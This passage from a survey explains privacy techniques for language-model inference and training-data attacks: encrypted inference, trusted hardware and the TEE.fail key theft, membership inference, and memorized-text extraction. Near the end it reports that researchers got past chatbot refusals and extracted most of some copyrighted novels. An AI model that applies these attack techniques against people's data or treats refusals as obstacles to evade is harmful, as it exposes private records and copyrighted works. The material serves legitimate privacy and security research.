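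Anyone who knew what a few of these ciphertexts stood for could soon find the key. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each ciphertext. In CKKS, the scheme that most of these systems use, each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications. The server must restore this capacity with a slow operation called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (2025) reports 5,890 bootstrapping operations for a 128-token prompt to Llama-3-8B.

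Linear layers again suit the method, because they need only additions and multiplications by known weights. CKKS cannot directly compute division, square roots or exponentials, so the encryption system Themis (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces each with a polynomial that is accurate over a limited range. By a standard bound, doubling the range can require a polynomial of twice the degree, which takes longer to compute.

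Language models make this worse because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the range by adding tokens before the prompt and by rotating the hidden states to spread each large value over many coordinates.

These steps still take up most of the time needed to produce an answer. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took more than 70% of that time in an earlier system. A softmax over 1,024 scores took 44 seconds in CKKS. Moving only the division to a second encryption scheme, which can look up results in a table, cut that to 22 seconds.

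You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, instead automated the division of work among graphics processors. The table compares recent results.

| System | Model | Encrypted tokens | Graphics processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | Llama-3-8B | 128 | Eight B200 | 43 s to process the prompt |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 366 s to process the prompt |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 94.5 s to process the prompt |
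| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s to process the prompt |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 | Eight RTX 4090 | 85 s to process the prompt, then 33 s per new token |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 512 | One A100 | 5.2 min per new token |

Sylph, a hand-tuned system cited by You and colleagues, took 20 seconds on the same eight processors. According to *Cerium*, a single B200 processes the same kind of prompt in 0.02 seconds without encryption and in 241 seconds with it, about 12,000 times as long.

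At Park and colleagues' speed, a 100-token answer would take almost an hour. Their system also leaves the first 3,968 tokens readable, so the user must put everything sensitive at the end. Yu and colleagues estimated their figure by timing parts of the model separately. Their approximations made the model only slightly worse at predicting text.

Fan and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, and their system would not detect a wrong answer from a dishonest one. The server learns the prompt's length but cannot read the answer, so it cannot guess the prompt from the answer as it can in split inference. The user still receives everything the model would normally reveal, including any training data it has memorized. Ma and colleagues add that hiding prompts from a provider makes abuse harder to detect.

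### Leaving the hard steps to the user

A user's device can run the steps that are slow on encrypted data. Zama's *Inference*, documentation for an encryption library, describes a setup in which the server runs the linear layers on encrypted data and the device computes attention and activation functions. They exchange about 18 MB per token for a Llama model with 1 billion weights.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) replaces encryption with masks. To get Mx, where M is a weight matrix, the device sends the server x + r, where r looks random. The server returns M(x + r), and the device subtracts Mr. Computing Mr directly would take as much work as computing Mx, so Maverick builds r from a few columns of a public matrix. Anyone can compute the product of M and that matrix in advance.

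The server does no extra work, but generating one token with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, takes 257 round trips. At 10 milliseconds each, these would add about 2.6 seconds of waiting per token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend this mode for machines in the same data centre, where a trusted graphics processor can pass most of its work to an untrusted one. In that setting, the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 produced 18 to 22 tokens per second with masks prepared beforehand. *SpliTEE* (2026) similarly divides the work between a protected processor and an ordinary graphics processor, but hides the inputs with noise.

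### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment decrypts the prompt and runs the model normally inside its protected area. The processor blocks other programs from that area and encrypts its contents in memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) tested two Intel versions, SGX and TDX. SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine. TDX is easier to use but requires trusting an entire operating system.

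Before sending anything, the user's device can check the server through remote attestation:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software in the protected area.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the chip's maker has certified.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt with a key that only the protected area can use.

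Remote attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. A program that logs every prompt would pass if its hash were on the approved list. Users therefore depend on someone having inspected the approved code.

The slowdown from protected hardware is small. In Chrapek and colleagues' tests on a single Intel processor, Llama-2 models produced 5–6% fewer tokens per second with SGX and 6–11% fewer with TDX. On machines with two processors, TDX reduced speed by 12–24%, partly because data moving between the processors must be encrypted. On Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, the reduction was 4–8%.

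Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. By Apple's account, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect, gives its staff no remote login to the servers, and deletes each request after answering. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address.

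In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a similar service for its Gemini models. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found three flaws in the attestation system, as well as a timing leak that could sometimes link a request to a user. Google considered the leak low-risk because other users' traffic adds noise, and said it was working on fixes. NCC Group concluded that the design limits exposure unless Google as a whole decides to expose users' data.

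Attestation also fails if someone steals the signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to record encrypted data moving between a server's memory and its Intel or AMD processor. The same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext, which helped them recover secret keys, including attestation keys. An operator with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected machine pass the user's check.

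Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. But the operator, whom the hardware is supposed to keep out, has the easiest physical access to it. The operator may not need a physical attack if the KV cache is stored unencrypted outside the protected area, as Luo and colleagues warn.

### Keeping the model on the user's device

A model that runs entirely on the user's device sends no prompts to anyone, but the device must be able to hold it. At 8 bits per weight, Qwen3-32B is about 32 GB. Merbaum and colleagues ran it on a laptop with 30 GB of memory, which had to keep rereading parts of the model from disk and took close to an hour to write 128 tokens. A desktop with a 16 GB graphics card took about ten minutes. They cite an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for the hardware to run Kimi K3, one of the leading open-weight models.

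| Option | Measured speed | Whom the user must trust | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | 10.6 s for a 64-token input to Llama-3.1-8B, plus 160 GB of keys | Two servers and a dealer not to collude | Prompt length |
| Homomorphic encryption | 33 s per token for Llama-2-7B on eight graphics processors | The server to compute correctly | Prompt length and running time |
| Protected hardware | 4–8% below normal on an H100 | The chip's maker, the software's authors and anyone who can touch the machine | Size and timing of replies; data outside the protected area |
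| User's own device | About an hour for 128 tokens from Qwen3-32B on a laptop | The software on the device | Malware, electromagnetic emissions, and any web searches the model makes |

Llama-3-8B needs only about 8 GB at the same precision, so it would fit easily on that laptop. Several of the encrypted systems use eight expensive graphics processors to run a model that many users could run privately at home. Fan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues treat the model's weights as public, so users would need only suitable hardware to do this. The case for encryption is stronger when a provider won't release its weights, but the best such models are probably far larger than any in these tests. Of the options here, only protected hardware is fast enough for a patient to have a conversation with one of those models about lithium.

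## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Encryption and protected hardware can keep a user's question from the server, but they don't protect the people whose records a developer used to train the model. A membership inference test tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is the least a model can reveal about it. Whoever runs the test must already have the record, or a close guess at it, so they learn only whether it was used in training.

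Knowing that a person's record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information about them. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recommend lithium doses, using only records of patients with bipolar disorder, and lets outsiders query it. An insurer has a patient's age, weight and blood test results but no diagnosis. If the insurer can tell that this record was in the training data, it learns that the patient has bipolar disorder.

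*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) measures only the extra risk that a person takes by being in the training data, not what a model reveals about everyone. For example, a hospital's model might show that people with weak kidneys need less lithium. That would also be true of patients who were never in the dataset, and a useful model cannot avoid revealing it.

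### The guessing game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the test as a game:

1. A developer draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The developer tosses a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they pick a record from the same population that is not in the training set.
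3. The developer gives the record to the attacker, who can query the model.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

Random guessing is right half the time. An attacker can often do better, because training reduces the model's error on the records it was trained on. The simplest attack labels a record a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer.

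The attacker has to work out how low a member's loss should be. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which imitate the target model but are trained on data the attacker chose. The attacker runs records through each shadow model, labels each output "in" or "out" according to whether the record was in that model's training set, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The attacker then applies the classifier to the target model's outputs.

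They tested this on services from Google and Amazon that trained models on customers' data. The attacker could train shadow models on the same service without knowing how it worked. An attacker without similar data could start with a random record, keep changing it until the target model classified it with high confidence, and use many such records to train the shadow models. On models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the median precision (the share of flagged records that really were members) was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. With shadow data generated this way, the attack on Google's models was still about 90% accurate.

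They also trained a Google model on 10,000 hospital stays in Texas to predict each patient's main procedure. The records included diagnoses such as schizophrenia and causes of injury such as drug misuse. The attack's precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them. The model predicted the right procedure for 66% of its training records but only 51% of other records, and the attack can exploit a gap like this.

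### Counting false alarms

In these experiments, half of the tested records were members. In an attacker's long list of candidates, the share of members will usually be much smaller, so the result depends on both the true positive rate (the share of members that the test flags) and the false positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags).

Suppose an attacker applies a test with a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1% to 10,000 people, of whom 1% are members. The test flags 20 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so its precision is about 17% (20 of 119). If half of the people were members, its precision would be 95%. The 70% precision in the balanced hospital experiment would drop to about 2% if 1% of candidates were members.

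Average accuracy doesn't show how reliably a test identifies members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the test in this example is right 59.5% of the time, because it gets 20% of members and 99% of non-members right. Carlini and colleagues found that the simple loss attack had almost the same accuracy, about 60%, on a network trained to classify small photographs. But of the 1% of images that it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. The attack's accuracy came from recognizing non-members, since a very high loss reliably indicates that the model has not trained on an image.

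Attacks with the same average accuracy can also do very different amounts of harm. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The table shows how this measure changes the ranking of attacks on the photograph classifier.

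| Attack | Accuracy on a balanced set | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| An attack limited to unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack | 63.8% | 8.4% |

### Comparing a record with itself

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) does better because it judges each record by a separate standard. Some records are so typical that any model predicts them well, so a low loss is weak evidence that the model trained on them. An unusual record might have a low loss only if the model trained on it.

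To judge a record, the attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p of the right answer and computes φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then computes the mean μ and variance σ² for each group, and compares the target model's value, φ_obs, with both curves:

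Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out),

where N(x; μ, σ²) is the height of the bell curve at x. The attacker flags the record if Λ is above a threshold, which they set high to keep false positives rare.

Suppose an unusual patient's record has an average φ of 4 in models trained on it and 2 in models trained without it, with a variance of 1 in both groups. If the target model gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%, φ_obs is 5 and Λ is e⁴, or about 55. The loss attack would treat a routine record with the same 99.3% identically, but if that record's averages are 5.5 and 5, its Λ is only 0.9, which is very slight evidence against membership.

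Even a ratio of 55 can leave membership doubtful. If 1% of the candidates are members, the odds of membership rise from 1:99 to 55:99, a probability of 36%.

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for the photograph classifier, each taking about six minutes to train. A version of the attack that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version identified at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

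A developer may be able to estimate the risk without running the attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. The gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data is a less reliable guide. Carlini and colleagues' photograph classifier was right about 90% of the time on new images, compared with 65% for a model trained on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection. Both classified all their training images correctly, so the first classifier had the smaller gap, but it was easier to attack at very low false positive rates.

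### Why pretrained language models resist the test

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of general text, a stage called pretraining. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training collection, the Pile, is public and has a held-out portion that the models never saw, so the researchers could fairly test whether the attacks distinguished training text from unseen text of the same kind.

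The main measure is AUC, the probability that a random record from the training data gets a higher score than a random record from outside it (0.5 for guessing). No attack reached 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. On Wikipedia articles with the largest model, using the loss alone gave 0.516. Subtracting a different language model's loss, to allow for how predictable the text was, gave 0.579. The other attacks did little better than guessing. They adjusted for how well the text compresses, compared it with slightly altered copies, or used only its least likely tokens.

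One reason is that pretraining usually passes over the data only about once, so each document affects a single weight update, and a huge number of updates follow it. Duan and colleagues found that the attacks worked better on models trained for more passes over the same data. On most Pythia models, success peaked early in training and then declined as the models saw more text.

The other reason is that members and non-members share much of their wording. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in held-out medical papers also appeared in the training collection. A model may therefore have been trained on many of a document's phrases without having been trained on the document itself.

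The tests also fail easily when a text is slightly changed. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the loss attack never flagged the altered text, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of texts that were not in the training data. A patient's forum post with one word changed would reveal almost as much as the original, but the test would indicate that the model had never seen it. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent from the model.

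### What a much more expensive attack achieves

These poor results might have been due to weak attacks. None of the five attacks trained shadow models, because pretraining even one large language model is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore ran LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random selections of up to 50 million web texts.

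Each attack used 128 shadow models, since doubling the number to 256 raised AUC by only 0.2%. Among models trained once on the amount of text considered efficient for their size, AUC did not consistently rise or fall with model size. It was highest (0.699) for the model with 85 million weights, lowest (0.547) for the one with 489 million, and 0.553 for the one with a billion.

Repeating training data made it easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights once on a full dataset, then trained another twice on half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. AUC was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two. Texts used late in training also tended to be at greater risk.

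LiRA therefore works on pretrained models, but not well enough to identify most members. It is also far too expensive to use against a leading model, because training 128 shadow models of the same size would cost 128 times as much as training the target. The attacker would also need a good sample of the developer's data. These experiments give a rough upper limit on how well tests that use less compute could work on similar models. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of leak, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it.

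### Fine-tuned models are at greater risk

Many organisations fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a small collection of their own documents, often several times over. Membership tests work best under these conditions, and the documents are often more private than web pages. The attacker may also have the original model and can use it to measure how well the text could be predicted before fine-tuning.

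Most earlier attacks subtract the fine-tuned model's average loss on a text from the original model's. Chen, Du and colleagues found that a few tokens can dominate this average (*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, fine-tuning a model on medical notes would make it much better at predicting common medical terms, which appear both in notes it was trained on and in notes it wasn't.

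The attack slides a short window along the text and counts the windows in which the fine-tuned model does better. The next table shows why this helps, using two made-up five-token texts and two-token windows.

| Text | Reduction in loss for each token | Average | Windows in which the fine-tuned model does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.26 | 4 of 4 |
| Non-member with one specialised term | −0.2, −0.1, 6.0, −0.3, −0.1 | 1.06 | 2 of 4 |

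The average points to the wrong text, because one term outweighs everything else. In the window count, that term can affect only two votes.

Across eleven datasets, the window attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2%. If 1% of candidates were members, about 13% of the people it flagged would be members. If half of the candidates were members, as might happen when an attacker has a hospital's patient list, 94% of those flagged would be.

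The attack needs the loss for every token of the text. An attacker can compute this from open weights, and some serving programs, including vLLM, can return it on request. Withholding the losses would not prevent every attack. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, used only a model's written answers. For each document, they had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions and labelled the document a member of the training set if the fine-tuned model got at least two right. The average AUC over six models, including GPT-4o, was 0.873.

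That threshold would produce many false alarms on a long list of candidates. If each question has four options, random guessing will get at least two of the four questions right 26% of the time. If 1% of candidates were members, fewer than 4% of the documents the attack flagged would be members, even if it caught every member. A stricter threshold would help, but with four questions the only stricter ones are three or four correct answers. A model can also learn an answer from another document, so the attack works best on facts that appear in only one document.

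Training several models on the same records increases the risk. A hospital might use one set of scans to train separate models for diagnosis, age and sex. If the models leak independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three weak signals with a ratio of 3 each combine to give 27. In practice the leaks overlap, so the combined ratio is smaller. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six. The increase was largest when the models did very different tasks.

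### Tests that detected dates and topics

Some researchers have reported much better results on pretrained models, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 or more. Many of them did not know exactly what was in the training data, so they used documents from before the model's training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. This breaks the rule that members and non-members must come from the same population. Later documents mention new people, products and events, so a test can succeed by detecting a document's age.

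Duan and colleagues measured the effect by keeping Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 as members and replacing the held-out articles with ones created after August 2023. With the same attack on the same 12-billion-weight Pythia model, their best AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

A simple way to detect this error is to run a "blind" baseline, a classifier that reads the documents but never queries the model. Any success it has must come from differences between the two groups of documents. *CheckMIABench* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, cites earlier work in which blind baselines beat published attacks. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), a blind baseline scored an AUC of 0.79 on code from GitHub, almost as high as the loss attack's 0.81. At a strict threshold, however, the loss attack identified 37% of members and the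 blind baseline identified none, so the similar AUCs do not show that the loss attack learned nothing from the model.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) treats training on a text like giving a patient a drug. Let Y(1) be the score the text would get if the model had trained on it, and Y(0) the score it would get otherwise. The effect of training on the text is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both scores for the same model, just as nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug. Researchers can still measure the average effect over many texts, most reliably by training many models and deciding at random whether to include each text.

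Training one model with a random half of the texts takes much less computation. The texts then influence one another's scores through the shared model, but Even and colleagues prove that the estimate is still accurate with enough texts, provided that no single text changes the model much. They also propose a correction for outsiders who study a finished model and cannot choose its training data. A classifier estimates, from the text alone, the probability π that a text belongs to the member group, and each non-member is weighted by π / (1 − π). A non-member with π = 0.8 has a weight of 4, and one with π = 0.2 has a weight of 1/4.

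They tested this by fine-tuning a small Pythia model on the titles of press statements from the Biden White House. When the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, the loss attack appeared to have an AUC above 0.95. With other Biden titles as non-members, it was about 0.6. The correction lowered the inflated figure to about 0.6. In another experiment, they trained a model with differential privacy, which limits how well any membership test can do. The uncorrected result exceeded that limit, so it could not be valid, while the corrected result stayed within it.

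The correction works only if every kind of member text has some counterpart among the non-members. If a classifier can separate the groups perfectly by date, no weighting can make them comparable. The correction measures a test's average performance and cannot show whether a particular text was in the training data.

In *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, Baidoo and Diboo (2026) urge researchers to stop relying on accuracy and AUC. They want studies to report true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% or less, compare attacks with random guessing, and take members and non-members from the same period. These requests are sensible, and Carlini and colleagues or Duan and colleagues had already made most of them.

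Baidoo and Diboo's proposed replacement is less convincing. It combines five signals into a score for each record and averages the scores over the whole dataset, so a few badly exposed people would barely affect the result. Baidoo and Diboo also say that Hayes and colleagues assembled their test data after training, although Hayes and colleagues assigned texts to training sets at random.

### Signals from inside the model and from the tokenizer

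Someone with a model's weights can look for signs of membership that do not appear in its output. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) measures how attention patterns change from layer to layer and how they respond when some tokens are removed. On Llama-2-13B, its classifier reached an AUC of 0.996 and caught 87.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. But these results come from WikiMIA, a benchmark that separates members from non-members by date, so the classifier may have learned to recognise newer articles.

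They also compared signals on GitHub code from the Pile, where this problem should be smaller. On a scale from 0 (members and non-members have identical scores) to 1 (their scores never overlap), the best attention signal reached 0.70, compared with at most 0.56 for the older attacks. But 0.70 is the best result from many attention heads (the parts of a layer that compute attention separately), and the highest of many noisy measurements will look good partly by luck.

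In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights slightly to make it worse at a given answer, then measured how far the hidden state moved. They report that, on fine-tuned models, this separated members from non-members much better than output-only tests. But their non-members were questions about events after the model's training, or questions paired with false answers, so the method might be detecting whether an answer fits the facts the model learned. The test sets also had only about 100 non-members each, so one false alarm would give a false positive rate of about 1%.

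The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives stronger evidence because researchers can test it properly. Its developer builds the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair. A string that is common in one source but rare elsewhere can become its own token. For example, OpenAI's vocabularies contain "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name.

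Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, trained shadow tokenizers with and without a given dataset, then checked which group's distinctive tokens overlapped more with those of the target tokenizer. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the attack had an AUC of 0.771, and a faster version using only one shadow tokenizer had an AUC of 0.740. Tokenizers with larger vocabularies leaked more. Removing rare tokens reduced the leak only partly and made the tokenizer less efficient.

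These scores are higher than most fair results on pretrained models, but the attack tests whole datasets, such as all the text from one website, and could not detect one patient's record. It works better on larger datasets. It also shows only what data the developer used to build the tokenizer, which is usually similar to the model's training data but may not be the same.

### Whether a test can prove that a model used a text

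A developer can run a sound membership test by setting aside random records before training and comparing them with the records used for training. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% requires thousands of held-out records, since a thousand would produce only one false alarm on average. The developer should also check that a blind baseline, which guesses membership without using the model, does no better than chance.

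An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book cannot easily prove it from the model's loss on the text. A low loss is evidence only if a model trained without the book would rarely have a loss that low, and the author cannot train such a model to check. Comparing the model's loss on other books is an imperfect substitute, because this book may be more predictable or websites may quote it widely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr titled *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*.

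An author can get better evidence by adding a random code to a page before publishing it. They would generate 1,000 random codes, put one on the page and keep the other 999 secret. Later, they would measure the model's loss on all of them. If the model had never seen the page, the published code would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The losses on the secret codes show how the model treats codes it has not seen, so the author would not have to guess. But a model that saw the published code only once may not have retained enough of it to detect, and the method cannot help with anything the author has already published.

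## Extracting memorized training text

Extraction makes a model output training text that the person prompting it may never have seen, whereas a membership test can only confirm a record that the tester already has. The standard extraction test takes a 100-token passage from the training data and gives the model the first 50 tokens. The model then repeatedly picks the most likely next token. The test counts the passage as extracted if the next 50 tokens, about 38 English words, match the original exactly.

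*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to 2021, when Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact training passages from a language model they could only query. Some of the passages were rare or sensitive. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, even though chatbots don't normally continue a passage that a user pastes in. Their longest exact match was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

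### How likely a passage is to appear

The standard test gives a yes or no, but chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so a passage may appear in some replies and not in others. The probability p of producing the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In n independent tries, the passage appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that one try produces the passage, is 1%, it takes 230 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing the passage, and about 2,300 if p is 0.1%. Someone with the model's weights can calculate p without any tries, by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

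*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as extractable if its extraction probability p is at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding for a 50-token passage because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

The standard test, in which the model always chooses the most likely token and only an exact match counts, can miss memorized text. When an early Llama model with 13 billion weights was tested this way on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it produced a slightly different text, so the passage would count as not extracted. When the model instead picked at random from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 14% chance of producing the exact passage and at least a 72% chance of producing it with no more than five tokens changed, added or removed.

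The chance of a near match is hard to calculate because there are so many variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing two of the 50 tokens gives more than a trillion variants. Estimating the chance by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, extend them, and add up the probabilities of those that end up close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as 20 random samples. It can miss some variants, so the true chance may be higher than the calculated one.

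The next table shows what share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose developer published its training data.

| How the test counts a passage as extracted | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's single most likely continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The chance of a match is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The exact-match standard test therefore found less than a quarter of the passages that the broadest test found.

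### Comparison with text outside the training data

A model can also produce text that matches its training data because the words are easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a matching output is evidence of memorization only if the model is much less likely to produce similar text that it was never trained on.

One test compared OLMo 2 32B's output on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. When the model had to produce only the next 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones. A study using only training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorized. With 50 tokens, the model matched 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the newer ones, which contained text from the training data.

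The two groups of articles come from different periods, as in some membership tests, and the newer articles are probably harder to predict. If so, ordinary prediction explains even more of the 10-token matches than this test indicates.

To judge a single passage, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculate its probability and the probabilities of N comparison passages. They then compute

(1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

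If none of 999 comparison passages scores as high as the tested passage, the result is 1 in 1,000. If the tested passage were unseen like the others, it would get a result this low at most once in a thousand times.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use the argument to question several earlier estimates, from studies by Chang, Karamolegkou, Wei, Liu and their colleagues that reported extraction from short matches without making this comparison. They also question a 2024 method by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a longer target text. The method had worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues got it to work equally well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the model memorized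 Gretzky's words, though it may have.

Some researchers instead conclude that extraction is unreliable evidence, because models can complete text that their developers removed from the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that near-copies of the removed text may have remained. The Wikipedia results of Cooper, Lemley and colleagues are stronger evidence than the short matches, because the team used 50-token continuations and found almost no matches among newer articles.

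Comparison text can also reveal memorization that nobody could extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They removed old quotations from the later books, such as the lines of Edgar Allan Poe in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. Then they looked for passages in each earlier book that were more probable than any remaining passage in the later one.

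By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of 10^−21, or an average of about 38% per token. At 1,000 tries per second, a passage at that threshold would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of appearing. Within a more realistic limit of 100,000 tries, the model would reproduce 12.3% of the book exactly and at least 18.7% with small changes. Each threshold is based on a single comparison book, but the finding is not very sensitive to the exact threshold. Raising the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* 100,000-fold still left 55.6% of the book above it.

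### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, and their users cannot see the weights. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. The only text they supplied from each book was its opening words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers got past this.

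The count includes only passages of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly and appear in the same order. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest nearly exact stretch | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
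| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other tests recovered 10% of the book or less, but even a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 produced none of that book's text, though it wrote a scene with the same characters and a similar plot.

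The researchers used different settings for each system and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, so these figures don't rank the systems by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because its refusals ended the main run after the first chapter. Further tests on later chapters recovered more text.

The control was a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the systems could continue its opening, and none could continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel. The control and the 100-word minimum make memorization by far the most likely explanation for the long matches. In December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems. The study does not show how the models that have since replaced them would behave.

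Extracting a novel for $120 matters for copyright law, even though it is an impractical way to pirate a book. If a model's weights legally contain a copy of a book, the developer may infringe copyright by making or distributing the model, even if nobody extracts the text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe two recent rulings that reached opposite conclusions. In November 2025, a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. A British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs it was trained on. US courts have not yet decided the question.

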